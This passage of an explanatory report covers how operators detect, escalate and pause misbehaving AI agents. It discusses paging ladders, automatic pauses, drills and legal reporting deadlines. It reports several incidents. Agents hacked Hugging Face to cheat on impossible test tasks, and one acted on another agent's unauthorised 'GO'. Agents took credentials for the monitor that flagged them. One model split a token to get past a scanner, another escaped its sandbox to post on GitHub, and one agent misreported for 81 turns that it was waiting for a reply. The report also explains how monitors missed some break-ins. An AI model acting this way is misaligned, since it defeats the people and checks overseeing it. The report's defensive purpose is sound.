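Sometimes no answer would help, because the task is impossible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a test with many impossible or nearly impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22 percent of the test, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the experts who built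 the test had suspected that a few tasks might be impossible. The models came to the same conclusion, which appears to have motivated them to cheat.

OpenAI calls the lack of a safe exit a key driver of the misconduct. The 93 percent figure alone doesn't prove this, since agents also spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find a message board. Earlier training also contributed by rewarding some complex cheating. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had found the correct answer because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it.

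The scoring example shows why an honest stop should earn points. If it earns nothing and a failed attempt loses no points, any chance of cheating successfully makes cheating worthwhile. If an honest stop instead earns 3 points and getting caught cheating loses 20, cheating raises the agent's expected score only when it has a better than 77 percent chance of getting away with it. But if every stop earned 3 points, the agent would also abandon solvable tasks on which it had less than a 30 percent chance of success. The grader therefore has to check whether the task really was broken. OpenAI is extending its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary.

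An experiment supports the idea that agents will report problems when they have a way to do so. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave programming agents a structured way to report faulty tests as soon as they encountered them. The agents exploited the faults to score points in 5.3 percent of cases, down from 23.6 percent, with no measured loss of performance. The change was to the agents' working environment, so an operator could try something similar without access to a model's training.

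When an agent calls for help, however, the call must reach someone with authority. One agent in the OpenAI incident paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

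### Problems that belong to no one

Agents in authorised teams can also leave a problem to one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals on the test's 100 patients, because catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

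Teams gave up on safety more often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with two weaker models. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well its model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaved on another task.

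Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the agents' records to find what went wrong. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, so they discovered fewer of its dangers. When they found one, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker for the news recommender.

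One remedy required any programmer with a safety concern to take it to the manager. This did not reliably close the gap, and neither did a group chat or having agents review each other's work. An instruction to escalate probably does little for an agent that sees only its own part and never runs the whole program. Making one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the complete system and free to change any file, worked better. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points, about as much as using a single agent did. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points.

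The study covers only Claude models, and its agents had to choose between two stated goals, which is different from noticing an unexpected failure. The safety lead was itself an agent, so an operator who copies the arrangement still has to give it a way to reach a person and specify which findings to report.

### Agents that report their own mistakes

Ordinary training gives an agent little incentive to report a mistake if doing so would lose it the reward for the task. OpenAI has tried to remove that conflict by having the model write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps any reward it received for the original answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an "anonymous tip line", except that the model can report itself and still keep the reward from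 its misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that models admit bad behaviour in the confession even when they hide it in the answer.

An agent that admits misbehavior only at the end of a ten-hour run may do so hours too late. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, instead trained agents to call a reporting tool when they secretly misbehaved, which cut undetected successful attacks from 56 to 6 percent for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit to hidden objectives when asked, which requires someone to ask in time. Questioning the trained models revealed hidden objectives almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 out of 1, while the untrained model lied and scored zero.

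The main objection to relying on agents to escalate is that an agent that misjudges its situation won't detect the need to. OpenAI's own results support this, since confessions usually fail because the model misunderstood its instructions or did not detect its mistake. An agent like the retailer's could honestly report that everything was fine, so better incentives don't fix this kind of failure.

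An agent can mistakenly believe it has already asked for help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a simulated software company where an agent had to get information from a colleague named Alex Turner through the company chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the study's failed runs, but no response removed the error.

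Self-reports are still worth having, though this is a strong argument against relying on them alone. Some of Anthropic's agents recognised that they were attacking real systems, and a reporting channel might have alerted a person months earlier. An agent can also report things about its plans that an outside monitor would have to infer. For mistakes the agent doesn't recognise, the operator needs a monitor that checks the results of the agent's actions rather than trusting the agent's account of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that independent judges of this kind could have reached most of the failures it examined.

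The combined benefit of the two methods depends on whether they miss the same failures. Suppose an agent reports 60 percent of its failures in time and a monitor catches 50 percent. If their misses are independent, only 20 percent of failures escape both. If the monitor catches only failures that the agent would have reported anyway, 40 percent still escape, the same as without the monitor. Training the agent on the monitor's alerts can make the two miss more of the same failures, because the agent can learn to evade the monitor.

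## Notifying the right person and pausing when nobody answers

An alert from a monitor or from the agent itself still has to lead to a stop. On 27 June 2026 an alert reached OpenAI's responders, who let the run continue, and in the retailer's case the first call went to an engineer who was asleep. An operator can make both problems less likely by deciding in advance how serious each kind of alert is, who gets the first call and who comes next, how long each person has to respond, and what happens to the agent if nobody answers.

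### Severity levels

Companies that run online services usually sort alerts by how soon someone must act. *On-Call*, a chapter in one of Google's books on keeping large services running, describes the system at Evernote, which makes a note-taking app. A P1 event pages the engineer on duty with an urgent call or message to their phone. A P2 event sends the team an email to handle the next business day, and a P3 event only appears on dashboards. Evernote also has a fixed list of criteria for its most serious incidents, so an engineer woken at night doesn't have to debate whether to call for help.

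For agents, the severity should depend mainly on the harm window. A monitor may be 90 percent sure that an agent has saved a report in the wrong folder and only 5 percent sure that it is paying strangers, but the second alert is the one worth waking someone for. A shop with several agents might use levels like these:

| Level | Example | Who gets the warning | Time to acknowledge | If nobody answers |
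|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trying to delete a live database or enter another company's system | Main and backup engineers, by phone at once | Software stops the agent first | The agent stays stopped |
| 2 | Paying refunds that no rule supports | Main engineer by phone, then the backup | 3 minutes | The agent pauses |
| 3 | Writing wrong data that the shop can restore for two days | Main engineer by phone, then the backup | 30 minutes | The agent pauses |
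| 4 | Leaving a section out of an internal report | The team, by email | Next working day | The agent carries on |

OpenAI has been developing a similar framework since its July incident. Its triggers include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. Staff can apply these triggers before they know whether any harm has occurred. The message board that an internal team saw in May would have set off the coordination trigger, however harmless it looked.

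### On call at Google

Google's engineers take turns being on call, day and night. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. Google derives these times much as the shop derived its deadline for the refund agent. A service that must work 99.99 percent of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so a single outage can exceed that limit if the engineer takes 15 minutes to respond.

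A short response time restricts what the engineer can do while on call. According to *On-Call*, an engineer with a 5-minute target cannot travel and must stay within arm's reach of a charged laptop with a network connection. A 30-minute target leaves time for a quick errand. One Google engineer recalls having three minutes after a page to get to a computer and start fixing the problem, in a new building with terrible phone coverage and Wi-Fi. A company should not expect to meet a three-minute target unless it asks someone to accept these restrictions.

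On-call coverage also needs enough people. Google limits on-call duty to a quarter of an engineer's time, so a team at one site needs at least eight engineers to keep two on call in week-long shifts. A team split between two distant time zones needs about six at each site, but nobody has to work nights. Google can send pages by email, text message, automated call and app. In some teams, the backup engineer receives any page that the main engineer misses.

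Google also aims for no more than two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because each takes six hours on average, including finding the cause and writing a review. The control-room standards described earlier would allow about 72 alarms in the same period, but most of those need only a brief adjustment. Google warns that an engineer who receives the same alert for the fourth time in a week is tempted to assume it has the same cause as before. That assumption is especially dangerous with agents, because a harmless retry and a real failure can set off the same alert.

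For most alerts, Google's teams write a playbook entry that explains the severity and suggests what to do. The on-call engineer is expected to reduce the effect on users before making the full repair. For an agent, this would usually mean pausing it before looking for the cause.

Many companies summarise their performance as the average times to detect, acknowledge and restore. The time to detect corresponds to detection latency if the company measures it from onset, and the time to acknowledge is close to notification latency. The time to restore runs until everything works again, including any repairs made after the agent has stopped. The retailer could not tell from these three averages how long the engineer took to stop the agent, although that time had to fit within the harm window.

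### A ladder for two in the morning

Suppose the refund agent misreads its rule at 02:00 and the monitor raises an alert at 02:05. The shop loses an average of $150 a minute and has to stop the agent by 02:20. The table compares an ordinary escalation ladder, which gives each person five minutes, with one calculated backwards from the deadline.

| Time | Five minutes per person | Worked back from the deadline |
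|---|---|---|
| 02:05 | Software calls the main engineer | Software calls the main engineer |
| 02:06 | | It calls the backup too and keeps trying the main engineer |
| 02:08 | | If nobody has acknowledged, it pauses the agent and calls the manager |
| 02:10 | It calls the backup | |
| 02:15 | It calls the manager, who answers at 02:17 | |
| 02:18 | | It pauses the agent unless someone has cleared the alert |
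| 02:27 | The manager stops the agent | |

If the manager takes ten minutes to understand the alert and act, the first ladder stops the agent seven minutes late, after an average loss of $4,050. Even the main engineer could miss the deadline. An engineer who answered just before 02:10 and needed ten minutes would finish at about 02:20, with no time to spare.

The second ladder has two time limits. If everyone is asleep, the agent pauses at 02:08, after an average loss of $1,200. If someone acknowledges the alert but hasn't reached a decision, the agent pauses at 02:18, after an average loss of $2,700. The second limit is needed because people often acknowledge a warning without understanding it, as the experiment with interrupting alerts showed.

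The shop loses less when nobody answers the alert than when an engineer answers and then hesitates. The 02:18 limit keeps the average loss below $3,000, but to stay below that amount in 19 failures out of 20, the shop has to stop the agent by about 02:11. Both problems disappear if the agent pauses as soon as the alert goes out and the engineer decides only whether to restart it. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much false alarms cost.

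### What the message should contain

A better message could have saved the retailer's engineer much of the time she spent working out what was wrong. It might report that the refund agent has paid two customers $500 each since 02:00 with no matching returns, and that at the usual rate the losses will reach the shop's limit at about 02:20. It would add that a pause would leave 14 customers waiting for refunds, and that the agent will pause at 02:18 unless someone clears the alert. The engineer also needs links to the two payments and the misread note, and a button that stops the agent.

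These facts should come from the payment records because an agent's own summary can be wrong, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent. The message should also list earlier alerts about the same agent or server. At OpenAI, such a list might have led the responders in June to what another team had observed in May.

The agent must not be able to change or block the notification. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained login details for the monitoring tool that had flagged them. The operator should therefore keep the paging system, the stop button and the passwords for both on systems the agent can't reach.

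### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

Stopping an agent should require less authority than restarting it. If an engineer needs a manager's permission to pause the refund agent, the manager's response time adds to the delay, and each minute costs $150. A restart can usually wait until someone has found the cause. OpenAI's early restart in July showed the danger of not waiting. The company now lets paged responders end an experiment, and it plans to define who can isolate systems and approve their return to use.

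The person who approves the restart should preferably not be the one waiting for the agent's results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work alone for very long periods. The monitor checks the whole session because individual actions can look harmless. In one session, a security scanner blocked the model for using a login token, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the parts later. If the monitor flags such behavior, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue after a false alarm.

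The user knows the task and can often resolve an alert fastest. But the user also wants the task finished, and people in the approval experiments approved many actions that went too far. For serious alerts, a second person should agree to the restart.

Stopping an agent also requires stopping everything it has started. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of software containers the agents had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 file stores the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt all tests of a given type, or all runs of a given agent, at once.

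### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor reviewed sessions of the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of completion. It covered 99.9 percent of that traffic, but it could not help during a long run because the review began only after the session ended. It also concentrated on coding, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a research test.

After July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to training and tests and adopted new rules for notifying staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, sets out the same commitments as the technical report. Each of them covers a different part of the total delay:

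| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| March: review within 30 minutes of a session's completion | Part of detection latency | The length of the session, and the time until a person acts |
| August: aim to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing | Most of notification latency | The time before the concern surfaces, and whether anyone has read the message |
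| August: page staff at any hour about the gravest alerts | Delays at night and at weekends | Less serious alerts |
| August: pause if the paged teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Response time | What happens if nobody answers |

OpenAI could meet these targets and still let an agent run for an hour after a concern surfaces. The refund agent would lose $9,000 in that hour, three times what the shop can tolerate. An hour may be quick enough for a slower failure. On 19 July, pausing the agents an hour after the alert would have stopped them 1 hour 40 minutes before they read OpenAI's stored secrets.

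The pause rule might also have changed the decision on 27 June, because on-call staff would have had to pause the run unless they could show the alert was false. That is a much better default for people who are tired and unsure. But the rule applies only to alerts serious enough for a page, so someone could still make the same mistake when grading the alert.

The first 30 minutes may also start later than they seem to. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews its work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. These layers should spare people many false alarms, but each takes time. If a concern "surfaces" only when the last layer passes it on, the target doesn't count the time spent in the layers.

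The largest gap in August was that OpenAI was still working on a system to end tests when paged staff do not respond "within a short period of time". OpenAI says its teams "are expected to pause" an activity if they can't clear the alert in time. A sleeping team can't do that, so without that system the agent would keep running. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the activity is "immediately halted", which makes the rule sound automatic.

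Live monitoring on this scale is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards use about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity they monitor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### Anthropic's blocking classifier

After its own incidents, Anthropic decided to stop the agent first and tell a person afterwards. It built a classifier, a model that sorts behaviour into categories, to monitor its tests in real time. The classifier flags an agent that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. It then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, so the flagged action does no harm even if nobody reads the alert for hours.

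This is a big change for Anthropic, which had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks outside organisations that test its less restricted models to use a similar safeguard. They have to give a monitor the permitted scope of the exercise, and the monitor must end any run that goes beyond that scope and notify a person.

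Ending the task works for a test, which the tester can run again, but it would work much less well for an agent halfway through updating a customer's database. The classifier protects only against the behaviour it looks for. It would not have stopped the retailer's agent from writing wrong addresses all night, because that agent never tried to leave its environment. When the classifier misses an escape, it also fails to alert anyone, so a separate monitor is still necessary.

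A model can learn to evade a monitor that affects its training, so Anthropic modified the version of the classifier it uses in training. It also kept some high-risk training tasks paused until someone could review them by hand or an updated classifier was ready.

### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

US stock exchanges introduced automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent, trading stops for the rest of the day. The two shorter pauses don't apply late in the afternoon. Nobody has to decide during the panic whether the fall is justified, and traders know in advance when the market will reopen.

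Even a short pause can help. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices and stock index futures plunged within minutes. An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. An engineer can't investigate an agent in five seconds, but a slower, more accurate monitor may have time to check the agent's next action.

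Badly chosen limits can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced stock market circuit breakers that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market early after a 7 percent fall. They closed the market on two of their first four days, and the authorities then suspended them. Because the limits were so close together, investors had a reason to sell quickly after the first pause, before the second limit ended trading for the day.

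An agent may also work around a limit it knows about. If any refund above $500 triggers a pause, an agent trying to finish its task could issue a $1,000 refund in three parts, much as OpenAI's model split the login token. The limit should therefore apply to the total refunded over a period, across all copies of the agent.

### When nuclear designers rely on operators

Designers of nuclear power plants have to decide which safety actions they can leave to people. Under the 30-minute rule, a common convention in Europe, they automate any safety action that an accident requires within the first half hour, and the plant has to stay safe for that time without its operators' help. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 uses minimum times that depend on the type of event. Designers have to automate an action if it is needed before operators can be relied on to diagnose the problem and act.

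Most operators would respond in much less than half an hour. The rule is cautious because the design has to work even with a confused crew on a bad night. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed how badly an early intervention can go. Emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but within minutes the operators misread the situation and cut back the flow. Meanwhile, coolant escaped through a stuck valve for more than two hours before anyone closed the valve behind it, and much of the reactor core melted.

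For each kind of failure, an agent's operator can compare the time left after detection with the time people reliably need to be notified and respond. The retailer had 80 minutes left when its monitor flagged the wrong addresses, and notification and response took 50, so leaving the stop to a person was defensible. The refund shop has only 15 minutes, so it would have to automate the stop if its engineers were as slow as the retailer's. Three Mile Island suggests that a newly woken engineer should not be able to cancel an automatic pause with one tap.

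### What a pause costs

An automatic pause sometimes stops an agent that was working properly. To decide whether to pause at once, an operator can compare the harm avoided with the work lost. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, r the harm per minute, w the minutes a person would otherwise take to stop the agent, i the cost of each idle minute and s the cost of restarting. Pausing at once is cheaper if:

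p × r × w > (1 − p) × (i × w + s)

For the refund agent, r is $150 and w is 13 minutes, from the alert at 02:05 to the limit at 02:18. If an idle minute costs $2 and a restart costs $30, pausing at once costs less on average than waiting whenever the alert has more than about a 3 percent chance of being real. For an agent that reformats internal reports and does 50 cents of harm a minute, the threshold is about 90 percent, so the shop should let that agent keep running until someone has looked.

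The calculation assumes that someone will soon clear a false alarm. A small company with nobody on call might leave the agent paused until morning. If its monitor raises one false alarm per 10,000 steps, as in the earlier example, a refund agent working ten hours a night would stop on about six nights in ten. The company can use an automatic pause instead of a night shift, but it still needs a precise monitor. Staff may also weaken a safeguard that interrupts them too often, as Uber did with its car's emergency braking.

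A narrower pause wastes less work. The shop can withdraw the agent's permission to pay refunds but still let it read messages and draft replies. It can also give a second, more accurate monitor a minute to lift the pause before anyone's phone rings. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to cut unnecessary interruptions.

Pausing is harder when it leaves a task half done. If an agent stops after charging a customer but before creating the order, the customer has paid for nothing. One remedy is to group such steps so that either all take effect or none do, and to pause only between groups. If the alert concerns the group itself, the software has to stop immediately and undo the completed steps. The agent should also record which steps it has finished so that it doesn't charge the customer again after a restart.

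Pausing one agent can disrupt others that depend on it. On 24 August 2015, automatic rules paused trading in individual US shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Traders then found it hard to value funds that held paused shares, which probably made the market disorder worse. Before pausing an agent that supplies prices or stock levels, an operator should decide whether the agents that use this data will stop too or continue with old figures.

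Pausing an agent also can't undo what it has already sent outside the organisation. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of one test only on Slack, the workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then submitted the results to a public project on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

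All these arrangements need a working monitor and paging system, which Wu's assistant did not always have. An operator can guard against a failed monitor by giving the agent permission to act for only five minutes at a time and having the monitor renew it. If the monitor crashes, the permission runs out and the agent stops. But one broken monitor can then stop every agent in the company, so the operator needs a spare.

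### Reporting deadlines for people outside the organisation

Some failures also harm customers or other companies, and the law may then require a report. The main deadlines are:

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data, to the data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible | On becoming aware of the breach |
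| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, Article 23 | Essential and important organisations, to the national authority or incident response team | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and a final report within a month of that notice | On becoming aware of a significant incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the market surveillance authority | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | On becoming aware of the serious incident |
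| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | On discovering the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to the state | 72 hours | On determining that an incident has occurred |

Not all of these apply yet. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 depends on the rules for high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those rules begin to apply in December 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limit it to high-risk breaches, but the 72-hour deadline applies until an amendment takes effect.

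Many agent failures would fall outside these laws. The GDPR covers only personal data. Most incidents SB 53 lists involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposes another company's passwords may not count.

Every deadline in the table runs from when the organisation learns of the incident, so none of them limits how long detection can take. A company that discovers a break-in after seven months and reports it the next day can meet all five deadlines, while one that discovers a break-in within ten minutes but reports it four days later would miss the 72-hour limits. Lawmakers had good reason to write the rules this way, since nobody can report an incident they don't know about. But the deadlines give companies no reason to look harder for incidents, and a company that never looks may never have to report one.

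Other duties partly make up for this. The GDPR requires appropriate security, and NIS2 requires organisations to have procedures for detecting and handling incidents. Attackers entered the systems of the hotel group Starwood in 2014, and its later owner, Marriott, did not discover them until 2018. Britain's data protection regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million for inadequate security, including poor monitoring. Such penalties may encourage faster detection, but they come years later and don't set a time limit for it.

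An operator also has to decide when it became "aware". European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. If a company's engineers knew in May but the warning didn't reach its leaders until July, the company should not expect a regulator to count the reporting deadline from July.

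The deadlines in the table are for telling authorities, but victims are often best placed to limit the damage. If an agent steals a company's passwords, the company needs to change them within hours, and a report to a regulator 15 days later won't help it do that. The escalation ladder should therefore name someone to contact affected outsiders, with a deadline based on what the agent took.

OpenAI has also set deadlines for telling the public. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company will publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, usually ones involving other companies, will take longer. Any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if overruled. The policy is voluntary, and its deadlines depend on someone first finding and classifying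 the case. OpenAI disclosed six incidents with the policy in September 2026, and the earliest had happened in October 2025.

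## Testing whether the warning arrives in time

The refund shop's second escalation ladder should stop a failing agent within 18 minutes. It may miss that limit if the paging software holds an old phone number or the monitor has lost access to the payment records. The shop can check by deliberately causing a harmless failure and timing the response.

### Running a drill

A drill for the refund agent could go like this:

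1. A tester who is not on call writes down the failure, the 20-minute deadline and what will count as a pass.
2. The tester opens several customer accounts that the shop controls, so any money paid to them comes back.
3. Software picks a random moment from all the hours when the agent works, and only the tester can see it.
4. At that moment, the tester puts a wrong refund rule in the agent's notes. The rule covers only the shop's own accounts, which then request refunds as often as a real failure would produce bad ones.
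5. The tester records when the rule went in, when the monitor raised an alert, when someone with authority acknowledged it, and when the agent took its last wrong action.
6. If the agent is still running after 20 minutes, the tester stops it and records a miss. Either way, the tester then removes the rule.

The drill has to begin with the failure itself. Sending the engineer a test page would show that her phone rings, but not that the monitor can recognise a bad refund. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an alert that was meant to go off when an assistant's language model became completely unavailable. The alert searched the log for a message that the monitored program had never written, but its automatic test passed because the test supplied that message.

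The tester should also note who or what stopped the agent. If the agent paused because nobody answered, the shop met its deadline, but the drill also showed that its engineers slept through two calls. At least one manager should know about the drill, so that nobody emails customers or reports a breach to a regulator. If a real incident begins, the tester should call off the drill at once.

### How many drills are enough

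One success proves little, since a system that misses half its deadlines will pass a single drill half the time. If a share s of failures would be handled in time, the chance of passing n independent drills in a row is:

sⁿ

With s at 95 percent, the chance is 5.1 percent for 58 drills and 4.8 percent for 59. So 59 drills without a miss show, with 95 percent confidence, that the operator handles at least 95 percent of such failures in time. A miss along the way raises the number required:

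| Share handled in time | Drills needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

After 60 drills without a miss, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 4.9 percent. Dividing three by the number of drills gives a quick approximation of this limit.

A good system can also easily fail the test. An operator who really handles 98 percent of failures in time has only a 30 percent chance of getting through 59 drills without a miss. The operator should fix the problem behind each miss, but an operator who restarts the count often enough will eventually get 59 passes by luck. The operator should therefore choose the number of drills and the permitted misses beforehand, and report every series, including the abandoned ones.

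At one drill a week, 59 drills take more than a year, and the company will probably change its model, its monitor and some of its staff in that time. A small company may have to settle for 14 drills without a miss, which support a weaker claim of at least 80 percent. That is still far more than most operators could show today. Operators can test the monitor alone on hundreds of planted failures in a copy of the system without waking anyone. This is the best way to study detection, but it doesn't reduce the number of drills needed to test the people.

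The results apply only to conditions like those in the drills. If all 59 drills took place in office hours, they don't test whether a warning would arrive in time at two in the morning. If they were held at random times around the clock, about 20 would fall between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., so each engineer in a team of eight would have their sleep disrupted on two or three nights. The team should agree to this in advance.

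### Why the average is the wrong figure

Suppose the shop runs 60 drills. Someone stops the agent after 10 minutes in 54 of them and after 90 minutes in the other six. The average is 18 minutes, comfortably within the deadline, but one drill in ten missed the deadline by more than an hour.

A percentile shows the problem. The 95th percentile of 60 delays is the 57th shortest, which here is 90 minutes. Percentiles also work when the tester cut some drills off at 20 minutes. Nobody knows how long those drills would have lasted, so the true average can't be calculated, but they still belong at the slow end of the list.

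In 59 random drills, there is a 95 percent chance that the longest delay is at least as long as the true 95th percentile. If the slowest drill took 17 minutes, the shop can be fairly confident that at least 95 percent of such failures end within 17 minutes. It should use the total delay from each drill, because adding the 95th percentiles for detection, notification and response doesn't generally give the 95th percentile of the total.

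### Why incident records look too good

Records of past incidents are a poor substitute for drills when measuring delays. They leave out failures that nobody has found yet, which makes the delays look too short.

If one failure begins every day, and people find half of them after one day and the other half after 100 days, the records at the end of the first month will contain about 15 failures, all found after one day. The average delay will appear to be one day, but the true average is about 50 days. More careful record-keeping wouldn't help, because nobody has found the other half yet.

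Planted failures avoid this because the tester knows how many there were and when each began, so one that nobody notices still counts as a miss. They can also give a rough estimate of how many real failures are still hidden. If staff found 45 of 60 planted failures, or 75 percent, and nine real ones over the same period, there were probably about 12 real ones, including three not yet found.

That estimate assumes that planted failures are as hard to find as real ones, which is doubtful because testers can plant only failures that someone has thought of. Anthropic admits that before its models broke into real companies, it had never tested them on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. It helps to base some planted failures on other companies' incidents and to ask an outsider to design a few.

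### A monitor with nothing to catch

Wu carefully tested a program meant to automate part of the reading by which people had found most of the assistant's silent failures, but the test contained no failures. The program, called the observer, checks the assistant's output every morning at 06:30. It applies five fixed rules to find signs of past failures, such as error codes in the middle of a news digest. If a rule fires, a language model examines the text and must support any claim of failure with an exact quotation from it.

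Wu first tested the rules on stored examples. They caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four healthy texts, but they missed all four failures of a new kind. For each known failure, Wu then switched off the rule that was supposed to catch it. The failure went undetected each time, which proved that the rule had been catching it. This is a sensible precaution in a system where 67 checks had once done nothing for months, but it tests the rules only on old material, not on failures planted in live use.

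In a trial run, the observer mistook the star ratings in about ten sources for suspicious repetition, and Wu corrected the rule. The observer then ran for 26 days in shadow mode, in which its alerts had no effect. Wu wrote down the conditions for going live before reading the shadow results, and set the rules for analysing the live results before reading those. This practice, called preregistration, stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis makes their own work look good.

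The observer then went live and raised no alerts in 12 recorded days. Its precision was therefore undefined, as Wu reported, and there was no delay to measure. Because the observer runs daily, anything it catches will be less than 24 hours old, but that limit comes from the schedule and doesn't show how well the observer detects failures. By early October it had added 56 more live entries without an alert.

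The quiet period gives some information about false alarms. If the days are independent, 12 days without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate as high as 22 percent of days, and 68 days with a rate as high as about 4 percent. The quiet period doesn't show whether the observer can catch a live failure. There may have been nothing to catch, partly because the earlier incidents had led Wu to improve the assistant's defences, or the observer may have missed something that nobody else has noticed. Of the 24 past incidents that Wu classified, 16 left no trace in the text the observer reads, so it could never have caught them.

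Wu could have tested the observer 12 times by planting one false digest on each of those 12 days. Wu could also have measured how long a person took to read the alert and act.

While preparing for the test, Wu checked the switch for taking the observer live and found that it was connected to nothing, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. On the first live day, an audit found that the observer's alerts reached the daily report too late to affect the scores they were supposed to lower. Wu lists ten such silent failures of the observer by the end of the study. Its ordinary operation revealed none of them.

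### Replaying old incidents

A replay feeds the record of a past incident to a monitor that was not running at the time. This tests the monitor on a real failure without waking anyone. Anthropic replayed the first three break-ins it disclosed.

Anthropic's new live monitors, built after the incidents to stop agents leaving their test environments, caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it runs, had a different purpose and did less well. It would have blocked 66 percent of the actions of Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, and 55 percent of those of Opus 4.7. It would have blocked 7 percent of the internal research model's actions, possibly because the attack looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the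 three incidents.

A third system, a monitor, reviews records afterwards. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, so it would probably have missed the most serious case. The agent's written reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and the monitor treated this claim as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The reasoning helped in the internal research model's incident, which the monitor caught only because the agent eventually wrote that it had done harm. An operator might therefore run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run flags anything.

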